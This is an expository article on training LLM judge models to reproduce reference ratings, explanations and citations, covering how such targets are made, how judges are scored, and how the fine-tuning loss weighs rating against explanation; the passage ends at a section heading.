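# Training evaluator models on reference ratings, explanations and citations

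## What an evaluator model is trained to reproduce

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that assesses the output of another model. It reads a task, a response and usually some criteria, then writes a verdict, which is either a score or a choice between two responses. Many judges also give reasons for the verdict, and some quote the passage that supports those reasons. Developers use judges to compare models, to supply a reward signal during training, and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Some judges are general-purpose models that follow a prompt, while others are trained further to reproduce a collection of earlier judgements.

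### Why models grade models

Human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly count the words a response shares with a reference answer. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which word overlap favors the wrong answer. The question is how many albums a band would have made if it had added two to its existing two. The correct answer, "4", scores 0.00 on ROUGE-1, a word-overlap measure, because the reference answer spells the number out in a sentence. The incomplete answer "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" scores 0.30. The paper's evaluator model, also called JudgeLM, reads both answers and gave them 10 and 1. Its smallest version graded 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight GPUs, or in 50 minutes when it wrote out its reasons.

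Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, gave three reasons to train a judge instead of prompting GPT-4, the usual choice at the time. Outsiders could not inspect GPT-4, its owner could change it without warning and so make old results impossible to repeat, and a modest evaluation could cost over $2,000. The first two reasons still hold, but cost is now less of a concern. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 prompted judges with list prices from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens, so reading a thousand-token chat costs at most half a cent.

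Training also teaches a small model to produce scores in the required format. Before this training, Vicuna-13B, the starting point for one version of JudgeLM, failed to output a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions. After training, JudgeLM failed on none. This makes the model more useful, but correctly formatted scores can still be bad ones.

Most people who use judges still prompt a general model. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used judges with no medical specialisation. The evidence on whether specialised judges are better is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they started from and found most of them more robust, while *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concluded that most specialised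 judges are too limited for general-purpose use. These findings are compatible, since a small model may improve considerably and still handle fewer kinds of task than a large one. Small models also start far behind. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with objectively correct verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 matched the label 96% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen 3 8B, a model of the size that researchers often train as a judge.

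### One judgement and its parts

Suppose a customer asks an online shop whether it can gift wrap some items. The agent replies, "We offer gift wrapping but it cost $4.99 per item". The customer explains that a friend's birthday is coming up, and they say goodbye. A second model summarises the chat, and a judge has to rate the completeness of the summary from 1 to 5. A training record for that judge could look like this:

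| Part | Content | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Task and transcript | Summarise the chat, including the customer's issue and its resolution; then the chat itself | Input |
| Summary | "The customer asked whether the shop could gift wrap the items, and the agent said that it could." | Input |
| Rubric | What completeness means, and what each score from 1 to 5 stands for | Input |
| Reference answer | A good summary, which mentions the price | Input (optional) |
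| Reference rating | 3 | Target |
| Reference explanation | "The summary gives the customer's question and the agent's answer. It leaves out the price of the gift wrapping, which is part of that answer." | Target |
| Reference citation | "We offer gift wrapping but it cost $4.99 per item" | Target |

The chat comes from *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, in which Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained judges to write ratings, explanations and citations. Their prompt asks only for a Yes or No. The five-point scale and the incomplete summary are made up for illustration.

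The word "reference" causes some confusion here because it has two uses. A reference answer is material for the judge to read, like an answer key, while a reference rating, explanation or citation is a target, meaning text the judge is trained to write. A citation counts as a target even though its words are already in the transcript, because the judge still has to find them and write them out.

An evaluator model's performance depends heavily on the inputs it is trained with. Each Prometheus training record contains four inputs (instruction, response, rubric and reference answer) and two targets (written feedback and a score). When Kim and colleagues trained the smaller Prometheus without the reference answer, its correlation with the scores in their own test set fell from 0.860 to 0.642. Some of the full version's skill therefore lies in comparing a response with a reference answer. A version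 of JudgeLM trained without reference answers had not learned to use them, so its agreement with GPT-4's verdicts fell from 75.9% to 73.1% when it was given them at test time.

### How the training works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking one of the likely tokens, adding it to the text and repeating. In the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in huge quantities of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning then uses the same objective on a small set of chosen examples.

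The examples chosen to train a judge are records like the one in the table. The training program gives the model the inputs and targets as one continuous text. It then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to each target token, given everything before it. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the target tokens.

The calculation normally leaves out the input tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this completion-only masking. It argues that a model should learn to write the response, and that predicting the user's text wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts. In the gift-wrapping case, the judge learns to predict the 3, the two sentences and the quotation, but not the customer's question.

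Training does not check whether the reference judgements are correct. The references often come from a stronger model, called the teacher. If the teacher mistakenly gives a summary a 5, training makes the evaluator more likely to give it a 5.

### Scoring one response or choosing between two

Rating the summary on its own is pointwise judging. In pairwise judging the judge sees two responses to the same task and picks the better one. Put the summary next to another that ends "for $4.99 per item", and the target becomes a preference for the summary with the price, with reasons and a quotation if the developer wants them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe this as the dominant way to use judges and write it as

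(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V̂)

where Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the two responses, C is an optional explanation and V̂ is the judge's verdict.

Scores are fairly easy to convert into choices. JudgeLM scores both answers at once, and the answer with the higher score is chosen. Prometheus learned to score only single responses, so Kim and colleagues tested it on pairs by scoring each response separately and, when the scores were equal, sampling again until one response scored higher. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs with human preferences, the larger Prometheus agreed with people 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the base model it was trained from and 89% for GPT-4. Converting choices into scores is harder, because people can prefer one summary to another even when both are poor.

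Pairwise judging also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular position. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first response half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from half by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5. Both models still gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same pairs again, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95. High reliability doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would also give the same verdicts each time.

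### How researchers score a judge

For pairwise judges the obvious measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that people preferred. The number needs a baseline, since a coin toss gets half of the pairs right. Cohen's kappa supplies one:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

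Norman and colleagues report that on MT-Bench, a popular benchmark with 2,391 expert comparisons, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance cannot fully explain it. Chance agreement would have to be about 71%, which requires very lopsided labels, and they describe the labels as balanced between the first response, the second and a tie. They exclude human ties when they compute accuracy, so the two figures probably cover different sets of items. Either way, it is worth checking what an agreement figure leaves out.

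A judge's rank can vary with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record correctness.

For ratings, the common measure is Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the judge's scores and the human scores lie on a rising straight line. A judge that gives every summary one point less than people do has a perfect correlation but never agrees with them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with a two-step test. Of 54 prompted judges, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.801) or better. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, therefore reports Spearman correlation for the ranking of the answers,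 mean absolute error for the typical distance from the human grade, and kappa for the pass-or-fail decision.

An evaluator's verdicts can be compared with its teacher's or with those of human annotators. The largest JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4, its teacher, on 89% of its own validation questions, and with human annotators on 75% of a different test set. Because the test sets differ, the 14-point gap doesn't reliably show how much agreement with humans is lost by imitating GPT-4. On the human-labelled set, JudgeLM scored higher than the 66% reported for GPT-4, but Zhu and colleagues took that figure from an earlier paper and did not rerun GPT-4.

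An out-of-distribution test uses data of a kind that was absent from training. Such tests matter because an evaluator can do much worse on unfamiliar data, as Prometheus did. On test items that GPT-4 had written by the same recipe as the training data, the larger Prometheus model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, whether or not it had seen the rubrics before. On three outside benchmarks, its correlation with GPT-4's grades was about 0.47. Kim and colleagues suspect that the long, detailed instructions in their data differ too much from the short questions in the benchmarks. Some of what Prometheus learned carried over, however, since the base model, without this training, had correlations of only 0.21, −0.02 and 0.27 on those benchmarks.

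Singh and colleagues distinguish between new questions, as when the shop starts to handle refunds, and new responses, as when a better model writes the summaries. They trained judges on maths and general-knowledge answers from weaker models, then tested them on answers from stronger ones. On the maths set, every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers. That drop could partly mean that stronger models make subtler mistakes, so it is fairer to compare two judges on the same strong answers. Judges trained on such answers always did better than those trained on weaker models' answers, by up to 7.6 points with a method that learns from better and worse judgements, but by very little with supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training data.

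### Assessment or imitation

An evaluator model that closely reproduces its references may have learned to assess quality, or only to write text that resembles an assessment. The training loss does not reliably distinguish the two, because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to the reference text.

On its own test set, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores. Each reference score was the score GPT-4 had been told to aim for when it wrote the response, such as a 3. When GPT-4 later graded the same kind of responses without knowing the intended scores, its correlation was only 0.74, even though it had written them. Kim and colleagues find this natural, since Prometheus was trained on similar data. Prometheus may have become a better grader of such responses than GPT-4, but it may also have learned the habits GPT-4 shows when it writes something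 mediocre on purpose.

In the gift-wrapping case, two judges could both produce the reference judgement exactly but arrive at it differently. The first compares the summary with the transcript and finds the price missing. The second relies on a surface cue, a feature that predicts the reference verdict without being a reason for it. In its training data, one-sentence summaries nearly always got a 3, with an explanation that something was left out and a quotation containing a number. The two judges have the same loss on this record, and their losses would probably stay close on new chats from the same shop. But if we add "for $4.99 per item" to the summary, keeping it one sentence long, the first judge raises its rating, while the second still gives a 3 and writes another fluent explanation for it.

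## Where the reference ratings and explanations come from

When one-sentence summaries nearly always get a 3, the cause is how developers made the training targets. Developers make these targets in four main ways. They can pay people to rate responses and explain their ratings, or have a stronger model do both. They can also choose a score first and have a model write a response and an explanation to fit it, or start from existing human ratings and have a model reconstruct the reasoning.

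| Method | Who sets the rating | Who writes the explanation | Does the rating come before the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Several people | The same people | Hard to tell, since people give both together |
| Teacher judgement | A stronger model | The same model | Depends on the order in which the model writes them |
| Score fixed in advance | The developer | A stronger model | Yes |
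| Reconstructed reasoning | People | A reasoning model | No, but developers keep only reasoning that ends in the human rating |

### People's ratings and people's reasons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released human preferences for 40,476 pairs of responses. Three to five people independently rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and each justified their rating in 10 to 50 words. Annotators could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use language models. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, and coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers.

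The researchers then dropped any pair for which an annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if those scores spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. Because the scale has no zero, three scores within two points of one another can favor different responses only if they are a mix of −1s and 1s. Such a mix averages −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, a tie, and Wang and colleagues left ties out when they trained their own models. On every pair that remains, the three annotators whose scores were kept preferred the same response, so none of their reasons should argue for the other one.

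Some of that unanimity comes from the cleaning. If three of five annotators prefer one summary and two prefer the other, the rules can delete the two dissenting annotations and keep the pair. The dataset's weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, is 0.89. The paper attributes this partly to the cleaning, so the figure doesn't show how often people agree on such pairs before any annotations are deleted. The rules remove some honest minority views as well as careless annotations, and they can't remove a mistake that three annotators share.

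The companies that recruit annotators may also influence the ratings. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding questions, and their scores cluster around −2 and 2. Translated supplied the annotators for questions in other languages, and their scores cluster around 0. Scale AI may have taught its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. The multilingual questions may also have been easier, and the responses to them more similar. A judge that learns to output preference strength will learn this difference too, whatever its cause.

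*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion dataset by the same group, contains longer human explanations. People wrote 2 to 10 sentences about a single response and had to begin with "The response is" and one of five levels from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", so every explanation starts by stating its rating. The researchers kept three explanations per response because people who agree on the overall level often notice different faults, and because a model trained on only one explanation might over-fit to it. For the gift-wrapping summary, one person might point out the missing price and another the missing birthday.

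Human justifications tend to be short. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write a rubric for each pair they used from the preference dataset. The rubrics were about 7.7 times as long as the human justifications, which puts the justifications at roughly 270 characters each. That is enough to name the deciding fault, but rarely enough to show how the annotator weighed it against everything else. Their training method relies on these justifications, and they warn that it may not help when a justification gives only generic guidance.

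Hong and colleagues also found duplicates in the data. After they removed the multilingual pairs and the ties, about 35% of the remaining rows had the same conversation and the same two responses as another row. Once they had removed those duplicates, about 918 of the roughly 1,553 validation rows also appeared in the training data. A judge trained on this data could therefore have memorized the answers to almost three-fifths of the validation set. Both groups report their main results on outside benchmarks, so the overlap doesn't directly inflate those results. But anyone who uses the released validation set to choose between judges should remove the overlap first. Checking the quality of individual annotations wouldn't reveal the duplicates, because a duplicated annotation can still be a good one.

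### Judgements from a teacher model

HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 annotators. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 instead for JudgeLM in 2023. They sampled 105,000 tasks from existing datasets, collected answers from 11 open models, added the reference answer to the pool and drew two answers at random for each task. GPT-4 then scored both answers and explained its scores. It did this twice per task, once with access to the reference answer and once without. The researchers used 100,000 tasks for training and the other 5,000 for validation.

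The researchers checked and re-annotated the validation records themselves, but they describe no such check for the training records. GPT-4's random mistakes partly cancel out over 100,000 records because nothing in the input predicts them. A judge can learn a consistent bias, though, because it is predictable. For instance, GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers, and it was probably grading some of them here, since JudgeLM's tasks come partly from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of answers that GPT-4 wrote.

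GPT-4 gave most records different scores with the reference answer than without it. Zhu and colleagues take this as proof that the gap between GPT-4's own knowledge and the reference answers has a large effect. They may well be right, but GPT-4 can also change its scores when it grades the same pair twice. A repeat run without the reference answer would show how much of the difference is noise.

They also tried to remove position bias by adding copies of the records with the two answers and their scores swapped. This evens out how often each position wins. But GPT-4 didn't grade the swapped pairs. If it had preferred the weaker answer because it came first, the copy repeats the mistake with the weaker answer in second place.

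One way to reduce a teacher's errors is to use several teachers. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, argue that a judge trained on one model's critiques inherits their flaws, and they built a pipeline called MultiCritique to filter those flaws out. It works in five steps:

1. Eleven models answer 10,700 queries, and the researchers use a reward model (a model that scores responses) to pick a weak, a middling and a strong response to each. This gives 32,100 records.
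2. GPT-4 writes a description of the task, a set of criteria and, except for maths and code, a reference answer.
3. GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B each criticise the response separately. A critique is a list of faults, each with its location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion it falls under and its severity.
4. GPT-4 reads all four lists and sorts every item into one of seven quality categories.
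5. GPT-4 merges the sound items, corrects or drops the others, and adds an overall comment and a score.

The four critics assess the response separately because, in early tests, one model's critique easily influenced the others. The dataset's training target is unusual because it includes the task description, the criteria and the reference answer, which the judge learns to write before its critique.

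If only Qwen notices that the gift-wrapping summary leaves out the price, merging the critiques can preserve that point. But GPT-4 writes one of the critiques, sorts the points, edits the result and is the only model that assigns a score. If it wrongly treats the price as trivial, the point is lost even when the other three models made it. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4 can sort points incorrectly.

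The results suggest that merging helps the explanations more than the ratings, which makes sense because the merged list of faults draws on four models while the score still comes from one. The researchers trained the same small model on different critiques and compared its ratings with human ones. The rank correlation was 0.597 with the merged critiques, 0.585 with GPT-4's alone and 0.547 with those of InternLM2-20B, the weakest teacher. The gain of about 0.01 over GPT-4 alone is too small to support a firm conclusion. In a second test, other models used the small model's critiques to revise maths and code answers. When it had been trained on merged critiques, 20.9% of the revisions were correct, compared with 18.4% when it had been trained on GPT-4's.

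### Explanations written to fit a score

Kim and colleagues made the Feedback Collection, the training data for Prometheus, in 2023. They chose each score before the response was written, whereas the responses in the datasets above existed before anyone graded them. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions and a reference answer to each that would deserve a 5. They then prompted GPT-4 five more times per instruction, once for each score from 1 to 5. Each prompt began with the score and asked for a response that would get it, followed by feedback on that response.

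The score therefore came first, then the response, then the feedback. The prompt defined the feedback as "an explanation of why the response would get a score of" the given number, and the last sentence of the feedback had to include "So the overall score is" and that number. The researchers used the same prompt to generate the response and the feedback because they found that this improved both. When they had GPT-4 generate every part of a record at once, it wrote similar responses and feedback for different scores.

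This method gives the developer a lot of control over the training data. The 100,000 records include 20,000 for each score, whereas ordinary grading produces a much less even spread. In Flask, a dataset of graded answers from 15 models, the scores leaned so heavily towards 5 that Kim and colleagues had to cut 67,500 training records to 30,000 to balance them. GPT-4 also had to write answers with the same number of sentences as the reference answer, whatever the score, so that Prometheus would not learn to reward length.

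The drawback is that the explanation may have nothing to do with how the response got its score. In the training data for Prometheus, the score came first, and the response and feedback were both based on it. The feedback still reads like the reasoning behind the score, because Prometheus learns to write the feedback first and the score second.

Suppose a developer asks GPT-4 to write a 3-rated summary of the gift-wrapping chat. If GPT-4 leaves out the price on purpose, its feedback can name that fault exactly, perhaps better than a grader seeing the summary for the first time. But GPT-4 may instead write a summary that includes the price and deserves a 5. Its feedback still has to end in a 3, so it must find some fault, such as the missing birthday. The birthday is missing, but the summary got a 3 because the prompt called for one. If the prompt had called for a 5, GPT-4 could have written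 the same summary and praised it for leaving out the small talk.

Human annotators may also justify a choice after making it, preferring a summary on instinct and then looking for a reason. But they read the summary before choosing, whereas the Prometheus scores were set before the responses were written.

A useful check would be to have a model or a person grade the response without seeing the score, and discard the record if the two scores differ. This would probably have removed many records, since GPT-4's own blind grades matched the intended scores only imperfectly. Checking whether the feedback agrees with the score would not help, because GPT-4 wrote the feedback to agree with it.

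In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extended the recipe to five more languages, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer because it was more fluent in them. They kept the feedback in English, since training on translated feedback gave poor results. To make pairs, they matched each response written to earn a 5 with the four others, and the 4 with the 2. They assumed that the response with the higher intended score was better, and had Sonnet write feedback for each pair. Sonnet also wrote 80,000 translations of deliberately varied quality.

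Training on targets made this way can still bring a judge closer to human opinion. On LitEval, a set of book translations assessed by students, the 7-billion-parameter M-Prometheus ranked translations with a Kendall's tau of 0.44 against the human ranking, compared with 0.18 for its base model. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On RewardBench, a set of general English comparisons, M-Prometheus did slightly worse than its base model, at 76.8% against 78.2%. One possible reason for the difference is that a mistranslation is easy to insert and point out, while a chat reply of a specific middling quality is much harder to write.

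### Reasoning reconstructed from human ratings

Most human datasets contain ratings without reasons, because writing down one's reasoning takes far longer than choosing a number. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, try to fill in the missing part with a reasoning model, which writes out its steps before it answers. They give the model the item and the instructions that the human raters used, but not the human rating. The model makes 16 attempts, each a line of reasoning that ends in a rating. For item i, the usable attempts are

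T′ᵢ = {t′ᵢⱼ : y′ᵢⱼ = yᵢ, j = 1, …, 16}

where t′ᵢⱼ is the reasoning in attempt j, y′ᵢⱼ is the rating it ends in, and yᵢ is the human rating. The first usable attempt becomes the reference explanation, which the paper calls a thinking trace.

Unlike in the Prometheus data, the reasoning here comes before the rating. But it is the model's reasoning, and the human rater may have thought something else. Zhang and colleagues say that a matching rating makes a trace more likely to resemble the human's thinking but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a person might give the gift-wrapping summary a 3 because the price is missing, while the model gives it a 3 because it is only one sentence long. The filter compares only the ratings, so it would keep the model's trace and add reasoning based on a surface cue to the training data.

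Sixteen attempts also make the filter lenient. If each attempt independently matches the human rating with probability p, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. A model that picked one of five ratings at random would have p = 0.2 and find a match for 97% of the items. A model with p = 0.1 would still find a match for 81%.

Unlike a random guesser, a real model often gives an item the same rating each time. The items most likely to drop out are therefore those on which the model's rating consistently differs from the human one, which are also the items where a human explanation would be most useful. The paper acknowledges that the method may struggle when model and human judgements are far apart. It presents the number of attempts as a compromise between the amount of computing and the share of items that get a trace. More attempts also make a match less informative, because they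 mostly add lucky matches on items that are hard for the model.

For datasets with several human raters per item, the researchers discarded items whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.0, then took the median score for each remaining item. A median may not reflect a single line of reasoning, since one rater may have taken off points for the price and another for a clumsy sentence. The researchers suggest that future work could reconstruct each rater's reasoning separately.

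They also tested explanations written by a model that had already seen the human rating, because some commercial models hide their reasoning. They removed every mention of the rating from these explanations and kept only those from which another model could still work out the rating. This filter removes empty explanations, but a persuasive argument for a wrong rating would pass.

That allows a rare comparison between reasoning that leads to a rating and explanations written to fit one. The researchers used both to rewrite the instructions for prompted judges, and measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau:

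| Task | Original instructions | Rewritten from explanations that fit a known rating | Rewritten from thinking traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging a short story is | 0.303 | 0.330 | 0.380 |
| Correctness of a chatbot's response | 0.354 | 0.376 | 0.370 |
| Consistency of a news summary | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.188 |

The traces did clearly better on the stories, and the other differences were small. On the chatbot task, however, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the human rating) rose from 1.92 to 2.28 with the explanations that fit a known rating and fell to 1.72 with the traces. This is mild evidence for reasoning that comes before the rating. It covers only three tasks and concerns written instructions, so the result might differ for judges trained on the two kinds of text.

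### How a teacher's habits enter the targets

These filters mostly check ratings and individual faults and do little about style, so the teacher's way of writing passes into the targets. Prometheus's feedback on one explanation of photosynthesis ends with "So the overall score is 3", the closing formula that GPT-4 had to use in the training data. One of the thinking traces opens with "Okay, let's tackle this rating", and a judge trained on it is trained to reproduce those words too. MultiCritique uses four critics, but GPT-4 writes the final text, so the wording is no more varied.

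Kim and colleagues measured how varied each part of their data is by counting distinct word sequences. The feedback had the lowest shares of any part, with 26% of two-word sequences and 66% of three-word sequences distinct. The responses had shares of 32% and 77%, and they are the fairest comparison because there are 100,000 of each. The feedback a judge is trained to write is therefore more repetitive than the responses it is trained to assess.

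Tone can carry over as well. When people compared feedback from different models, they found GPT-4 more critical than GPT-3.5, and Prometheus more critical still. The balanced scores may have contributed, because four-fifths of the training records have a score below 5 and their feedback has to explain what is wrong with the response. The training data therefore contains far more criticism than it would if the scores were as high as those in Flask.

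A benchmark can hide such habits if its labels come from the same teacher model as the training data. GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some of RewardBench's hard chat questions. Wang and colleagues point out that this favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Human labels and labels that a program can check avoid that particular problem.

Much of the teacher's wording may matter little for the ratings. Zhang and colleagues made traces with two reasoning models from different developers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and trained the same base model on each set. The average Kendall's tau with human ratings was 0.281 for one trained model and 0.280 for the other, although results varied more on individual tasks.

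## How one loss covers the rating, the explanation and the citation

The loss in supervised fine-tuning covers every token of the teacher's wording, even where that wording matters little for the ratings. The target contains far more explanation tokens than rating tokens.

### One sum over the whole target

Supervised fine-tuning is the most widely used way to train judges, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024). The developer joins the rating, explanation and citation into one target of T tokens. For a record with inputs x, the cross-entropy loss is

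L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the target's t-th token, and p is the probability the judge assigns it given the inputs and the earlier target tokens. The sum leaves out the input tokens, which the training program marks with a label meaning "ignore". The algorithm in *POTracker* (2026), a paper on writing power-outage reports, uses −100 as that label.

Since each target token belongs to one part, the sum can be split:

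L = (E + C + R + D) / T

E, C and R are the summed losses over the explanation, the citation and the rating, and D is the loss on the marker that ends the text. If the reference rating is 3, R depends only on the probability of "3", so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to 4 or to 1. Some other losses treat the rating as a number and differ between the two cases.

Papers differ on whether to divide by T. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges for 72 languages with a loss that sums the token losses in each record and averages over records. *VCORE* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, also divides each record's sum by its length. This keeps the relative weight of the parts within a record the same but changes the weight between records, so a rating in a 45-token target counts four times as much as one in a 180-token target. If poor summaries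 get longer explanations because there is more to criticise, their ratings will count for less.

### What a better rating is worth

Suppose the target for the gift-wrapping summary has 150 explanation tokens, 28 citation tokens, one rating token and one end marker. The rating is then one token in 180, or 0.6% of the target.

If training lowers the loss on a 150-token explanation by 0.2 per token, the summed loss falls by 150 × 0.2 = 30. Each reference token becomes about 1.22 times as likely, going for example from a probability of 0.50 to 0.61. If training instead raises the probability of the correct rating from 0.4 to 0.9, the sum falls by ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 = 0.81, about 1/37 as much. Even raising it to 1 would lower the sum by only 0.92. The explanation tokens would have to become only about 0.5% more likely on average to lower the sum by 0.81.

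The total loss is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge rates. If the explanation improved as above while the probability of the correct rating dropped from 0.4 to 0.1, the total loss would still fall by more than 28. A developer has to track R separately to see how the ratings change.

A token's share of the training signal can differ from its share of the target. For each target token, the loss pushes up the model's raw score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A rating with a probability of 0.4 gets a push of 0.6, while a predictable word with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on long reasoning, a minority of tokens with high losses provided most of the signal, and many of them were words that mark a turn in the argument. Hong and colleagues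 found a similar concentration in a judge's own text, using a different loss that compares the judge with a copy of itself that is also given the human justification. Words that name a criterion, such as "readability", made up 0.4% of the tokens but 11.1% of the loss.

Some explanation tokens also indicate the rating. Once the judge has written that the summary "leaves out the price", a 5 is unlikely. Prometheus's feedback ends by stating the score in words, so the score appears in the explanation before it appears as the rating. Training on these tokens is partly training on the rating, so more of the target concerns the rating than the count of one token in 180 suggests. But many explanation tokens would be the same whether the summary got a 2 or a 4.

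### Rating first or explanation first

A developer also has to decide which part comes first. Write r for the rating, e for the explanation and c for the citation. If the rating comes first, the probability of the whole target is

p(r | x) · p(e | x, r) · p(c | x, r, e)

If the explanation comes first and the rating last, it is

p(e | x) · p(c | x, e) · p(r | x, e, c)

These are two ways of factorising the same joint probability, so a perfect model of the references would give the same answer with either. A real judge may give different answers because it generates text from left to right, and each part can depend only on the text before it.

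JudgeLM writes the scores first, so its explanation can't influence them. A user who needs only the scores can save a lot of time by stopping it there. But the explanation has to follow whatever rating the judge has written. If the judge wrongly gives the gift-wrapping summary a 5, the explanation will most likely praise the summary.

Prometheus writes its feedback first, and so does its successor. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, define judging as a mapping from an instruction, a response, a reference answer and criteria to a pair (feedback, score), in that order. They cite earlier experiments in which prompted models agreed better with people when they wrote feedback before the score. With this order, the rating depends on the particular explanation the judge happens to write. Its overall probability of giving a rating is an average over all the explanations and citations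 it could have written:

p(r | x) = Σ p(e, c | x) · p(r | x, e, c)

Each run samples one term from this sum. In one run the judge might mention the missing price and give a 3, and in another it might praise the summary for being brief and give a 5.

The order also changes what the judge can learn from the rating token. With the rating first, the judge has to predict the 3 from the transcript and the summary alone. With the explanation first, it predicts the 3 after a reference explanation that already describes the fault and may include the score. The judge could then assign the 3 a probability of 0.99 before it has learned anything about summaries, and it would learn little more from the rating token than to copy the number. It would have to learn the assessment itself from the explanation tokens.

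Zhu and colleagues tested both orders with the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM and 3,500 training records. They measured agreement with GPT-4, and also how often the verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places:

| | Rating first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Same verdict after the swap | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| Verdict changed in favour of the first position | 19.8% | 15.1% |
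| Verdict changed in favour of the second position | 6.7% | 10.6% |

They conclude that writing the explanation first reduces position bias without improving agreement much. Nearly as many verdicts still changed with the swap, but the changes favoured the first position less heavily. The dataset may also suit putting the score first, because its explanations can refer back to scores the reader has already seen, as in one that ends a criticism with "hence the low score".

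Experiments with prompted judges show that it can matter a great deal whether the score or the reasons come first, but their results differ on which order is better. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had models score 25 sets of dialogues that contained faults such as repetition. In one setting, GPT-4's mean score was 5.34 when it gave its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. A difference in means doesn't show which scores were more accurate. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared scores with human annotations, on a scale from 0 to 2, and found better agreement when the score came first. This order also cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026) puts four sub-scores before a short rationale so that the rationale can't influence them, but doesn't present this ordering as an experiment.

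These results are compatible if the value of an explanation depends on the task. Checking a long summary against a transcript takes several steps, and writing them down can help the judge. Deciding whether a sentence mentions a given topic may take one step, and in that case writing an explanation gives the judge more chances to change its score without good reason.

Even an explanation that comes first doesn't fully determine the rating. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a judge trained to label users' prompts as safe or unsafe. It writes an argument for each label, compares the two and then outputs a label. Two people checked 200 of its outputs and found that the label matched the conclusion of the written reasoning in about 85% of them. In some of the rest, the reasoning may have had no clear conclusion. The training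 targets may also have contributed to the mismatches. The base model wrote the reasoning without seeing the correct label, and the researchers then appended that label, so some targets may contain reasoning for one label followed by the other.

### The cost of a correct paraphrase

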